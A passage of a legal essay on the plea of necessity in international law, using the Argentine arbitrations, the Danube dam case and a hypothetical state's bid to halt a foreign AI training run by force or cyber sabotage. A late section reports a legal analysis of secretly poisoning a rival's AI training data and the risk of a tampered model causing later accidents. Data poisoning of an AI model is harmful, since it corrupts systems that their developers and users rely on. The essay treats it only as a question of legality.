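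Manton rejects both approaches. The LG&E approach would excuse almost anything a government included in a recovery plan, while the CMS approach makes the plea nearly impossible, because economists can always suggest another policy. He would count an alternative only if the state could have carried it out and it would have averted the danger. A tribunal that cited dollarisation would then have to ask whether Argentina, which had used up much of its foreign currency in 2001, could have replaced all its pesos with dollars, and whether the change would have helped a country whose troubles came partly from an overvalued currency. This is the most convincing reading of the condition. It is still strict, because a remedy that would have worked defeats the plea even if it was expensive.

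The two tribunals also differed over who had to prove contribution. CMS seems closer to the general rule that a state pleading necessity must prove its case. The Commission says that a state's contribution bars the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Manton would go much further and bar the plea only if the state intended to cause the emergency or knew that its conduct was virtually certain to do so. He notes that Venezuela succeeded in the *Orinoco* case even though the commission that heard it blamed the situation on Venezuela's own "grave error". But his standard is hard to reconcile with the Danube dam case, in which the ICJ said that Hungary could not rely on a situation it had helped to bring about.

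Part of the disagreement was over Article XI of the investment treaty, which is separate from Article 25 and allowed each country to take measures necessary for public order or its essential security. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on Article XI and used Article 25 to support its conclusion, which makes the award weaker authority for the general plea. The CMS tribunal conflated the two rules and rejected both defences.

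### What did the annulment committees say?

The losing party in this kind of arbitration cannot appeal, but it can ask a committee to annul the award, though only for certain serious defects. In 2007 a committee criticised the CMS tribunal for confusing the treaty clause, Article XI, with the plea of necessity. If Article XI applied, Argentina had not breached the treaty, whereas necessity becomes relevant only once there is a breach. The committee called this a manifest error of law, but it had no power to annul an award for such an error, and Argentina still had to pay.

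Committees annulled two similar awards against Argentina in 2010. In June, one annulled the award to the energy company Sempra because the tribunal had not applied Article XI at all. In July, another annulled the award to Enron. It found that the tribunal had adopted the opinion of the investor's economist instead of deciding for itself, as a legal question, whether Argentina had another way to protect its essential interests. It made much the same criticism of the tribunal's finding on whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis.

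The Enron committee also listed questions that the tribunal should have considered. One was whether a state can plead necessity if a lawful measure was available but much less likely to work. The committee gave the example of an unlawful measure with a 90 per cent chance of being 90 per cent effective and a lawful one with a 50 per cent chance of being 60 per cent effective. Another question was whether a tribunal should judge the options with hindsight or on the information that a reasonable government had at the time.

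The committee did not answer these questions. Manton doubts that tribunals could compare probabilities so precisely. He suggests a minimum threshold, under which a state should have used a lawful measure if it would have averted the danger, even if the unlawful one was more effective. He also favours judging the alternatives with hindsight, because an innocent state should not suffer for another state's mistake. That is fair to the innocent state, but it is in tension with the Commission's view that a state can establish the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Under Manton's approach, a government could be right to fear a disaster and still lose its plea because a lawful remedy came to light years later.

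### What happens if the plea succeeds?

Because necessity covers a breach only while the peril lasts, the LG&E tribunal set start and end dates for Argentina's excuse. A time limit would also work for a debt or a temporary shutdown of State B's chips. It offers much less protection when the act is irreversible, as bombing the *Torrey Canyon* was and ruining an AI model would be.

Article 27 leaves open whether a state that pleads necessity must pay compensation. The International Law Commission gives a good reason for requiring payment in some cases: otherwise a state could protect itself at the expense of an innocent one. But the Commission sets no rule on when payment is due, and expects the states concerned to settle the matter between them.

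The Argentine tribunals also disagreed about compensation. The CMS tribunal thought Argentina would have owed it even if its plea had succeeded, while the LG&E tribunal left investors to bear the losses they suffered during the emergency. The argument for compensation is stronger between states. An investor may have accepted some risk of an economic crisis when it put money into a country, but it is harder to argue that a state accepted the risk of a neighbour destroying property on its territory.

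### Is the act justified or only excused?

Lawyers have never settled whether necessity makes an act lawful or only excuses it. The phrase "circumstances precluding wrongfulness" suggests justification, but the Commission also wrote of "a justification or excuse". Vaughan Lowe, who came up with the example of the speeding driver, argued in 1999 for treating such defences as excuses, because excusing a breach shows understanding without approving of it.

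Early writers on international law do not settle whether necessity is a justification or an excuse either, as Sloane shows. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius wrote that a state with no other way to defend itself could intercept goods on their way to its enemy, but normally had to make restitution. Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a starving nation could take food by force from neighbours who refused to sell it, and that a state which seized foreign ships or wagons in an emergency should pay for their use if it could. A duty to pay suggests an excuse, because a lawful act would leave no wrong to repair. But Vattel also wrote that necessity makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, and Sloane warns that the modern distinction between justification and excuse may not fit either writer.

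Sloane explains the difference between the older law of necessity and Article 25 with the example of starving people in a lifeboat who kill one of their group to survive. They might argue that the law cannot bind people in such a desperate position, or that one death was a lesser evil than several. The older law resembled the first argument, because it gave priority to a state's existence and did not weigh the harm to others. Article 25 is closer to the second. English and American criminal law generally treats choosing the lesser evil as justified, but not when it means killing someone.

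Manton draws on the ideas of both excuse and justification. He describes necessity as a defence to the responsibility that would follow from a breach, as lawyers usually describe an excuse. He also insists that the breach must do less harm than it prevents, which is the usual reasoning behind a justification.

Whether necessity justifies an act or only excuses the state that commits it could affect states that help. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. Suppose an ally gives State A the intelligence it needs to disable the chips in State B. The ally has assisted a lawful act if necessity justifies the shutdown, but it may need its own defence if necessity only excuses State A.

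### Does the plea invite abuse?

Manton compares necessity to a safety valve. Without it, a state in desperate trouble would have to choose between disaster and breaking the law. He believes the conditions for the plea are strict enough to prevent abuse. He argues that Germany could not use it to excuse an invasion of Belgium today, because necessity cannot excuse a breach of the peremptory ban on force.

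Sloane is more worried about who will apply the conditions. National legal systems can allow a defence of necessity because legislatures and courts control its use, but international law has no reliable equivalent. He also warns that a government that fails to meet the conditions of a treaty's emergency clause could try again under the general plea in Article 25. Argentina argued both defences. Tribunals could limit this by holding that a detailed emergency clause excludes the general plea, as Manton proposes for human rights treaties.

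Tribunals have usually been strict, which supports Manton, but many disputes never reach a ruling. In 1995 Canadian officials boarded and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Canada said this was necessary to stop overfishing, while Spain denied that conservation could justify the arrest. Canada and the European Union settled their part of the dispute that year with an agreement that preserved each side's legal position, and Canada agreed to release the ship. Spain took its own case to the ICJ, but the Court held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction, so no judge decided whether seizing the trawler had been the only way to protect the fish.

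## How certain and how near must the danger be?

A state that pleads necessity has usually acted before the harm occurs, so its case depends on how certain and how near the harm must be. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had stopped work on dams it was building with Czechoslovakia, because it feared for the region's ecology and Budapest's drinking water. The Court held, by fourteen votes to one, that Hungary had no right to do so.

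### The Danube project

On 16 September 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a "single and indivisible operational system of works" on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. The works would generate electricity, make the river easier to navigate and protect its banks from floods. The two countries would share the costs and the electricity equally. The treaty also obliged them to protect water quality, nature and fishing, but it had no clause on how either country could leave.

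A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would create a reservoir of 60 square kilometres. Most of the river would then flow through a bypass canal in Czechoslovakia to a large power station at Gabčíkovo. The engineers designed Gabčíkovo to run in "peak mode", storing water and releasing it twice a day when demand for electricity was highest. A dam with a smaller power station at Nagymaros, further downstream in Hungary, would even out the resulting surges. The two governments never agreed on the final operating rules, and this later hurt Hungary's case.

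Work began in 1978. In 1983 the partners agreed, at Hungary's request, to delay the project by four years, and in February 1989 they agreed to speed it up by fifteen months. Public criticism of the project was intense in Hungary, and the country's political system was changing. On 13 May 1989 the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros for studies that it expected to finish by the end of July. In July it prolonged the suspension and extended it to Dunakiliti, and on 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros. The Dunakiliti dam was already 90 per cent complete that spring, but at Nagymaros there were only some dykes and the temporary barrier behind which the dam was to be built.

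Czechoslovakia protested, but offered to negotiate limits on peak operation, or even a ban, and to allow fifteen more months for Nagymaros so that Hungary could study the ecology. The talks failed, and in November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute dam upstream, where it owned both banks. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river into the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up in 1993, and Hungary and Slovakia took it to the Court by agreement.

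### What Hungary feared

Hungary said a "state of ecological necessity" had existed in 1989. In the upper sector, the plans guaranteed the old riverbed only 50 cubic metres of water per second, or 200 in the growing season, while the canal could carry 4,000. Hungary predicted that groundwater would fall across most of the Szigetköz, a region of side channels on its bank of the river. It also predicted that stagnant water from the reservoir would seep into the remaining groundwater, and that the river's plants and animals would die out.

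The danger at Nagymaros was easier to understand. Hungary argued that the dam would make the river erode its bed downstream, around the island of Szentendre. Wells on the island drew river water filtered through the banks and supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. If the riverbed sank, the wells would produce less water, and it would be dirtier.

Slovakia replied that Hungary was far too pessimistic. It accepted that ecological problems could have arisen but said that engineers could have remedied most of them. It also said that Hungary's predictions were based on an extreme form of peak operation that nobody had agreed to.

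A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported in June 1989 that the risk of building the system as planned was unacceptable. But it also said that nobody could be certain the harm would follow, and it recommended long and thorough studies. This may have been good scientific advice, and it was a sensible reason to pause construction, but it was poor evidence for a plea of necessity.

### When is a danger a "peril"?

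The Court took its test from draft Article 33, the 1980 version of what is now Article 25. Both countries accepted that text as the standard, which partly explains why the Court declared the plea customary law with so little analysis. Sloane points out that the Court did the same in its 2004 opinion on the Israeli wall, where it had no such agreement to rely on.

In paragraphs 51 to 53, the Court confirmed that Hungary was not the sole judge of its own plea and turned to the conditions. On the first, it had "no difficulty" accepting that Hungary's concern for its natural environment in the region related to an essential interest, even though the country's existence was not at stake.

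In paragraph 54 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice said that "peril" implies a risk, as opposed to damage that has already happened. A state does not have to wait for the damage. But the peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", which in this case was 1989, and "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice". Hungary's uncertainties, however serious, could not by themselves prove that a peril existed.

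The peril must also be imminent. The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said that it goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But it added that a peril that will appear only in the long term may still be imminent if the state can establish that the peril's realisation, "however far off it might be, is not thereby any less certain and inevitable".

A peril that is years away can therefore count as imminent if it is certain enough. Suppose that chemicals from a foreign factory are moving through the ground towards a city's only source of water. The city's government may be able to call the peril imminent today if the chemicals are bound to arrive in twenty years, but probably not if they might disperse harmlessly on the way.

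Both sides had filed an enormous amount of scientific evidence, and the judges had spent four days visiting the river, but the Court held that it did not need to decide whose science was better. In practice this favoured Slovakia, because Hungary had to prove that the peril was real, grave and imminent, and unresolved doubts counted against its case.

### Why Hungary lost

In paragraphs 55 and 56 the Court examined the two sectors separately. It found that the dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros were mostly long-term and, more importantly, uncertain, because the partners had not decided how far they would use peak operation. Even if Hungary had shown that the reservoir would eventually be a grave peril, the Court would not have considered it imminent in 1989.

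The threat to Budapest's water looked "more serious and more pressing", and here the Court relied on other reasons. Dredgers had been taking building materials from the riverbed near Szentendre before 1980 and had already lowered it to the depth the treaty required. Much of the harm had therefore happened years earlier, and the danger did not arise "entirely out of the project". This is an odd reason, because the Commission's draft does not require a peril to have only one source. A dam that made an existing problem much worse could surely create a peril of its own.

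The Court's better argument was that Hungary had alternatives. It could have regularly added gravel to the river to replace what the current carried away, or treated river water to make it drinkable. Both would have cost more than relying on the wells, but the Court said that cost did not determine whether a state of necessity existed.

In the upper sector, the Court found the peril distant and uncertain, because the damage would come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. It again cited the Academy's report, in which the scientists had written that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. Hungary also had some control over the water, because the Dunakiliti dam was on its territory and the treaty allowed it to take extra water from the river in return for a smaller share of the electricity.

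The Court added in paragraph 57 that negotiations were under way in 1989 and might have led to changes in the project without Hungary having to abandon it. It also held that, even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not rely on it because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. In 1989, when by its own account scientific knowledge had advanced considerably, it asked for the work to go faster, then suspended it just three months later. The Court acknowledged that a government in political transition might struggle to act consistently, but still rejected the plea.

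Hungary had thus failed several conditions, and in paragraph 58 the Court said it did not need to consider whether stopping the work had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. The judgment is therefore a weaker precedent on uncertainty than its fame suggests. Better scientific evidence alone would not have won the case, because Hungary would still have had to overcome the findings that it had other options and had helped bring the situation about.

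### Necessity does not end a treaty

Hungary also argued that its temporary state of necessity had become permanent and entitled it to terminate the treaty. The Court disagreed in paragraph 101, holding that a treaty may be "dormant" during the emergency but still exists. A state that expects a danger to last for decades can therefore plead necessity for as long as the conditions hold, but it can end the treaty only with its partner's agreement or on a ground for termination under the law of treaties.

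The Court found that Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully, by diverting the river. Each country therefore owed the other compensation, and the Court suggested that they cancel their claims. It also said there was no longer any point in building the Nagymaros dam, because both sides had given up peak operation.

### The case for Hungary

Only Judge Herczegh, the Hungarian member of the Court, voted for Hungary on its plea. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh* (1997), he accepted the majority's test but argued that Hungary had met it at Nagymaros. He relied on an old legal distinction between a future event that may never happen and one that is sure to happen at an unknown time. Nobody could say whether the wells would lose a given share of their output in five years or in ten, but he considered it certain that they would produce less and worse water in the relatively near future.

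Herczegh drew much of his evidence from Slovakia's own written case, which explained that dams in Germany and Austria held back sediment and that the river downstream, without new material, had begun to erode its bed near Bratislava. He saw no reason why a dam at Nagymaros would affect the river at Budapest any differently. On the point about dredging, he replied that the authorities had stopped it in 1980 after Budapest's water services raised the alarm, that the riverbed had then begun to recover, and that the dam would have reversed that recovery.

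Herczegh thought that the majority had also misunderstood the timing. Before Hungary built the dam there was no peril, and once the dam was in place there would be lasting damage instead of a peril. Requiring Hungary to wait until the danger was closer meant requiring it to finish the dam and wait for the wells to fail. He wrote that states have a duty of "prevention and not merely of reparation".

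He also doubted that the alternatives were realistic. He asked how much gravel it would take to protect the two branches of the river around Szentendre, which are together 1,000 metres wide and 70 kilometres long. Treating river water for a city of two million people would be very expensive. Building another dam below Budapest to counter the effects of the first would only move the problem downstream and eventually require yet another dam.

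Herczegh is more persuasive than the majority on the erosion of the riverbed. He described how the damage would happen and pointed to the same process upstream, while the majority never explained why the erosion was doubtful. He is less persuasive on the alternatives, because he admitted that all of them were possible in theory, and a lawful remedy is still available even if it is expensive. His opinion would have been stronger if he had estimated the cost of the gravel or the water treatment.

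He also argued that if nobody should build the dam in 1997, as the Court concluded, then nobody should have built it in 1989, because the ecological objections were the same. But the Court dropped the dam because the partners no longer wanted peak operation. Czechoslovakia had offered in October 1989 to discuss that change, which supports the majority's view that Hungary could have kept negotiating.

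Even Herczegh, the judge most sympathetic to Hungary, called necessity "debatable" at Dunakiliti, where the damage was further off and Czechoslovakia had more to lose. He would have treated the ecological risk there only as a mitigating factor, so he would not have fully excused Hungary for acting on a danger that it could not show to be certain.

### Does the peril have to be certain?

The International Law Commission adopted a softer test when it completed its articles in 2001. In its commentary, it acknowledged that experts will often disagree about environmental dangers or the safety of large structures. It said that some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the state has clearly established the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Commission cited the Danube judgment in the same passage and did not suggest that it was departing from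 that judgment.

The two standards are compatible if we separate uncertainty about whether a danger exists from uncertainty about whether it will lead to disaster. Suppose engineers inspect a dam just across a border and find a deep crack. They agree that the next major flood could bring the dam down, but nobody knows whether such a flood will come this year. The state downstream can prove that the danger exists, but not that the disaster will happen. If the engineers could not agree on whether there was a crack at all, the state would have only a suspicion. Hungary's position in the upper sector was closer to this second case, because its scientists said they could not yet evaluate the effects.

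Some of the Court's language supports this reading. The Court defined a peril as a kind of risk, and so accepted that the harm might not occur. In paragraph 56 it asked whether the peril was "sufficiently certain", which suggests that certainty is a matter of degree. The phrase "certain and inevitable" appears only where the Court explains how a distant danger can count as imminent, so it need not apply to a danger that is already close.

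This reconciliation does not cover every case. If the cracked dam is likely to fail within the next thirty years, but may well survive, the peril is clearly established but neither near nor inevitable. A tribunal that followed the Commission's formula might accept the plea, while one that followed paragraph 54 literally would reject it. The judgment has more authority than the commentary, and the Commission kept the word "imminent" in Article 25. A state facing a probable but distant danger should therefore expect to lose, unless it can show that its last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass and persuade the tribunal to treat that as imminence. Herczegh's argument about timing tends to support that approach, but the majority did not adopt it.

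### Catastrophes with low or unknown odds

Sloane attributes the growing number of necessity pleas partly to a sense that catastrophic threats have multiplied. His examples include terrorist attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001 or worse, nuclear weapons in the hands of a "rogue state", global warming and pandemics. Few states could prove in advance that a particular disaster of this kind was inevitable. For instance, governments can be confident that another pandemic will occur, but they can rarely show that a given outbreak abroad will become one.

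The objection to the Court's test is that it gives too little weight to the size of the harm. Suppose two dangers are both ten years away, one certain to kill 1,000 people and the other with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The second has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, a hundred times that of the first, but under a literal reading of paragraph 54 only the first could be imminent. Article 25 separately requires the peril to be grave, but nothing in the Court's reasoning allows an extreme harm to compensate for a low probability.

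Unknown probabilities are harder still, because the evidence may arrive too late. The Hungarian scientists wanted five years of data from the finished works before they would make a firm forecast. Engineers can change how they operate a dam if the data reveal a problem, but some disasters cannot be reversed. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

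Hungary used this precautionary principle in its case for terminating the treaty. The International Court of Justice was sympathetic to the general idea, writing in paragraph 140 that environmental protection requires "vigilance and prevention" because the damage is often irreversible. But it expected the two countries to apply that idea together by renegotiating how they ran the project. Herczegh regretted that the majority had not applied the same thinking to the events of 1989.

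The two questions should be kept separate because a government that takes precautions at home mostly burdens its own people, whereas a state that pleads necessity has broken an obligation to another country, which may have done nothing wrong. If a small chance of an enormous disaster were enough, a government could justify almost any breach by imagining a large enough disaster. A probability of one in a thousand would be hard to disprove, and a court would have no reliable way to tell a careful estimate from an invented one.

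Stopping a project as a precaution can also be dangerous. The Court noted that leaving the nearly finished works at Gabčíkovo unused could have caused serious environmental problems as well as heavy financial losses. A rule that excused Hungary for acting on an unproven danger might have had to excuse Czechoslovakia for doing the same when it diverted the river.

The better criticism of the test is that it does not vary with what the state does. Herczegh insisted on judging Hungary's decisions separately, and they differed greatly. In May 1989 Hungary paused work for less than three months on a dam it had hardly begun, to study the risk. In October it abandoned the dam for good. The majority held both decisions to the same standard and rejected them. A more flexible rule could accept weaker evidence for a short, reversible pause than for a permanent breach, if the state could explain how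 the harm would occur and used the pause to learn more. The Commission's formula leaves some room for such a rule, but the Court has not adopted one.

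## Can necessity excuse force, or only milder measures?

Most international lawyers think a state cannot use the plea of necessity to excuse military force. If they are right, State A cannot rely on the plea to bomb the data centre, however great the danger, and necessity could excuse only milder measures. One argument for this view is that Article 26 bars states from excusing breaches of peremptory norms this way. Another is that the UN Charter already lists the exceptions to its ban on force. If states could add necessity to that list, a government that had not suffered an attack and had failed to persuade the Council could use force anyway.

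The argument from Article 26 is better known, but it works only if the whole ban on force is peremptory, as the lawyer Christian Schaller holds in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ cited a statement by the International Law Commission that the ban was a conspicuous example of such a norm. Yet the Commission's lists of peremptory norms from 2001 and 2022 include the ban on aggression but not the wider ban on force.

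Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) argue in *The Plea of Necessity* that the general ban on force cannot be peremptory, because peremptory norms allow no exceptions and states may use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the other state's consent. Their argument does not settle the matter, because lawyers can define the peremptory norm as a ban on force outside those situations. Similarly, a ban on murder needs no exception for self-defence, because killing in self-defence is not murder.

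### Ago's limited incursions

Roberto Ago, who proposed the original article on necessity, suggested in 1980 that some uses of force are too limited to be aggression and so fall outside the peremptory ban. The International Law Commission (1980) discussed this idea in relation to short operations on foreign soil, such as crossing a border to stop an armed group preparing an attack, rescuing people detained by hostile groups, or neutralising a source of trouble that threatened to spread across the border. In each case the other state had a duty to deal with the danger but could not or would not do so.

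State A would rely on the example of trouble spreading across a frontier. It could argue that the data centre was the source of the trouble and that an air raid would be over in minutes. But it would first have to show that State B had a duty to stop the training run. B would reply that the General Assembly lists bombardment as an act of aggression. The Assembly's definition lets the Security Council decide that an incident is too minor to count, but the Council is unlikely to decide that about the destruction of a large industrial site.

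Even if A won this argument, its plea could still fail. Article 25 makes necessity unavailable when the obligation itself excludes it, and the Charter may exclude it for every use of force, including force that is not aggression. The Commission saw this problem in 1980 but declined to resolve it because it did not think interpreting the Charter was its task.

### Belgium's plea over Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, without Security Council authorisation, to stop Yugoslav forces' attacks on Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the ICJ, and at the hearings on 10 May Belgium defended the legality of the bombing more fully than the others did.

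Belgium mainly argued that the intervention was lawful, according to the transcript published by the International Court of Justice. Its counsel, Rusen Ergec, pointed to Security Council resolutions that had identified a threat to peace and warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe". He said that NATO had no designs on Yugoslavia's territory or independence, and that it was protecting values that are themselves peremptory, such as the ban on torture. He also noted that the Council had rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing. Belgium also pleaded necessity in case this argument failed, as Gintis records in *Legality of Use of Force (Serbia and Montenegro v. Belgium)*.

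Ergec's argument about peremptory values does not establish a right to use force, although State A could invoke it by saying that it was protecting its people's right to life. A peremptory ban on torture forbids states to torture people, but it does not follow that one state may bomb another to enforce the ban. The Council's resolutions did not help Belgium much either, because they described a threat without authorising anyone to use force against it, and rejecting a condemnation does not amount to authorising force.

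That morning, Yugoslavia had already argued that the ban on force is peremptory, as *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* (2021) reports. The Court never chose between the two positions. In June 1999 it refused to order a halt to the bombing because it did not appear to have jurisdiction, and in December 2004 it confirmed that it had none.

In the commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission acknowledged that states had sometimes pleaded necessity for military action abroad, particularly for humanitarian intervention. But it left it to the primary rules on force to determine whether such intervention is lawful without the Security Council's approval, so a state that wants to bomb for humanitarian reasons has to find a right to do so in those rules.

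International lawyers have not agreed that such a right exists. The Institut de droit international, a long-established association of international lawyers, debated humanitarian intervention at its session in Santiago. Verhoeven (2017), in *Humanitarian Intervention/Humanitarian Actions*, reports that most of the objections were to using force for humanitarian purposes, and that the resolution the Institut adopted avoided most of the problems. NATO was responding to massacres that had already happened, so a state with only forecasts of an AI catastrophe would have a harder case to make.

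### Could force be illegal but excusable?

Vidmar, in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*, accepts that the Charter prohibits both unauthorised humanitarian bombing and first strikes, but proposes that necessity could excuse the state afterwards in extreme cases. He prefers this to creating new exceptions, because governments would interpret them broadly and make the ban vague. The ban would stay clear, and a state that broke it would have to plead necessity case by case. Vidmar thinks this is what lawyers meant when they called the Kosovo bombing "illegal but legitimate".

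Vidmar finds historical support in the *Caroline* steamboat incident of 1837. Lawyers usually treat it as a precedent for anticipatory self-defence, but he agrees with the Commission that it was a case of necessity. Even if they are right, it is a weak precedent for State A, because it took place more than a century before the Charter, and the Commission itself says that the law on force then had "a quite different basis".

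Vidmar's proposal has the advantage of excusing a desperate act without falsely calling it lawful. But his essay does not address Article 26, which applies to every ground in its chapter of the articles, including necessity when it is treated as an excuse. To excuse an air raid on Vidmar's approach, A would also need Ago's argument that the raid did not breach a peremptory norm.

A could more realistically hope for leniency. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain had cleared mines from Albanian waters without Albania's permission after mines damaged its ships. The ICJ held that this sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, but it treated Albania's failure to act as an extenuating circumstance and ordered no remedy beyond a declaration. A court might be similarly lenient to a state that acted in real fear of a catastrophe, though bombing a building in another country is far more serious than clearing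 mines from a strait.

The stricter view prevails mainly because of the Charter and how states behave. Governments that use force abroad almost always claim self-defence, consent or Security Council authorisation, which suggests that they do not expect necessity to be accepted. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected a right of humanitarian intervention. At the 2005 World Summit, UN members agreed that collective force to protect people from atrocities should go through the Security Council. Article 26 also supports the stricter view, but that view does not depend on it.

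### When does a cyber operation count as force?

An air raid is plainly a use of force, but A's other measures would work through computers. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ used the phrase "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a minor frontier incident. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adapts the phrase to the lower threshold of force. It treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. Remotely opening a dam and flooding a town would qualify, because blowing up the dam would have the same result.

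The same reasoning applies at the higher threshold of an armed attack. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self defence*, operations that kill or seriously injure a number of people, or cause significant damage to property, would undoubtedly be armed attacks. The United States has long argued that any illegal use of force triggers the right of self-defence. If B took the same position, A would have to be careful even with a small operation, because B could claim a right to answer it with force.

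It is much less clear how to classify an operation that causes no physical damage. Some lawyers count an operation as force only if it causes physical damage or injury, while others, including Arimatsu and Schmitt, think it is enough that a system permanently stops working. France and the Netherlands have said that they do not rule out treating some operations without physical effects as force. The second view makes sense where the owner has to replace the equipment, because a permanently disabled chip is as useless to the company as a melted one.

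Financial loss is a weaker basis for calling sabotage a use of force. When states drafted the Charter in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures. A ruined training run could cost a company an enormous amount of money, but that would not be enough in itself. The Dutch government has left open the possibility that very serious economic effects could be enough, but it seems to have had damage to a whole economy in mind, which one company's lost project would rarely cause.

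State practice offers little guidance, because states seldom say how they classify operations against them. Many lawyers consider the Stuxnet worm, which had physical effects, a use of force.

### Sabotage in the AI race

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen applied these rules to AI in a 2024 post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They asked whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI programme by data poisoning, which means secretly altering the data a model learns from. They concluded that this would probably not be a use of force, and noted that no state had described even Stuxnet as a use of force.

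The rule against intervention is harder to avoid. Corn and Jensen judge whether an operation is coercive by the outcome the saboteur intends, and give little weight to whether the data are public or private. The operation could be coercive if the United States wanted to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice. Corn and Jensen believe a carefully designed operation could avoid violating this rule too, and that international law would not otherwise forbid it.

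This conclusion seems too generous to the saboteur, because the post does not discuss sovereignty as a separate rule. Arimatsu and Schmitt found in 2021 that only the United Kingdom had questioned whether that rule exists in cyberspace, while all the other states that had directly addressed the point accepted it but disagreed about how much interference breaches it. State A would also have difficulty denying that it wanted to control B's policy, because it intends to stop a project that B's government has chosen to permit, so it should assume that it needs a defence.

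Corn and Jensen's analysis also shows why that defence might have to be necessity. They think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so self-defence would be ruled out. They add that it is not usually prohibited intervention either, so the United States could not usually treat sabotage as a countermeasure. If the same is true of the company in State B, few grounds other than necessity remain.

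Corrupting an AI model may also have effects long after the operation. Corn and Jensen recall the Farewell Dossier episode of the early 1980s, in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with tampered software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. A sabotaged AI model could cause a similar accident if its developer used it in a chemical plant without noticing the defect. An operation that had at first harmed only data would then have caused an explosion, and B could make a fairly strong case that A was responsible. A could reduce this risk by making the damage so obvious that nobody would use the model.

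### What do states accept in cyberspace?

Rule 26 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* largely follows Article 25 and covers a peril "whether cyber in nature or not". State A could therefore invoke the rule to justify a cyber operation against a dangerous AI system even if nobody had hacked A. The rule's text omits two of Article 25's conditions, on harm to other states and on the invoking state's own contribution to the crisis, but Schaller points out that the manual's commentary includes both.

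The manual's experts disagreed about whether necessity can excuse force. Some said that only self-defence or the Security Council could justify force, and that force always harms an essential interest of the state that suffers it. Others would allow it in limited circumstances. They feared that a state might otherwise have no lawful response to an operation that was too mild to be an armed attack, or whose author it could not identify. They also noted that an operation can count as force without destroying anything.

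This last point is the strongest. If permanently disabling a server counts as force, a rule that necessity can never excuse force would treat it like an air raid, although disabling a server endangers far fewer people. The argument that states would be left with no response is weaker, because the law already forbids them to use force as a countermeasure, even when they have been wronged and have no other effective remedy.

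Governments have been more willing to accept the plea for cyber measures in general. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* quotes statements by France and the Netherlands (2019), Germany, Japan, Norway and Switzerland (2021), Sweden (2022) and the Czech Republic (February 2024). Japan, Sweden and Switzerland do little more than refer to the general rule, but the other five give some idea of what they would allow.

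Germany accepts that a state may carry out active counter-operations even where it cannot rely on self-defence or countermeasures. It also says that a peril can be grave without physical injury, and the Czech Republic and the Netherlands take similar positions. Norway gives the example of a state that disrupts a hostile operation running through a third country's infrastructure, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. The example helps State A because the third country need not have done anything wrong.

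France says that measures taken out of necessity "remain peaceful", which is hard to reconcile with a use of force. The Netherlands describes necessity as a temporary suspension of a state's obligations and requires the threatened damage to be "objectively verifiable". A shutdown that A can reverse fits the Dutch description well, but ruining the model does not, because the company's work is lost for good.

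None of the eight statements says that necessity can excuse force. They also deal mainly with hostile cyber operations, whereas A would be acting against a company's research. Article 25 does not limit the plea to hostile acts, so A could reasonably extend it, but it would be relying on a general rule without a precedent. As of 2017, Schaller knew of no state that had pleaded necessity in response to a cyber incident. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, found that states still rarely invoked necessity and mostly did so in economic disputes.

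Schaller warns against relying on the plea too readily, because in cyberspace events move quickly and motives are hard to read. B might see its largest data centre go offline and conclude that a wider attack had begun. Schaller suggests that states agree on procedures for such emergencies, based on the 1969 convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. That convention requires consultation, notification and compensation. But if A warned B, the company might have time to copy the model or move the training run elsewhere.

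Lahmann is more open to the plea but identifies several questions that states have not answered. In his example, malware is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline, and Norway traces it to a server near Moscow. Norway has no time to find out who is responsible, but it could destroy the server remotely. Lahmann would judge whether this was the only way to stop the malware by asking whether Norway had prepared an emergency plan and worked through its milder steps first. If it had, he would give Norway the benefit of the doubt even if a later investigation found a gentler remedy. He would also normally expect Norway to notify Russia before acting.

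The Tallinn experts thought that a state would not lose the plea of necessity merely because it had failed to protect its networks, but Lahmann thinks it should lose the plea if its complete negligence helped to cause the emergency.

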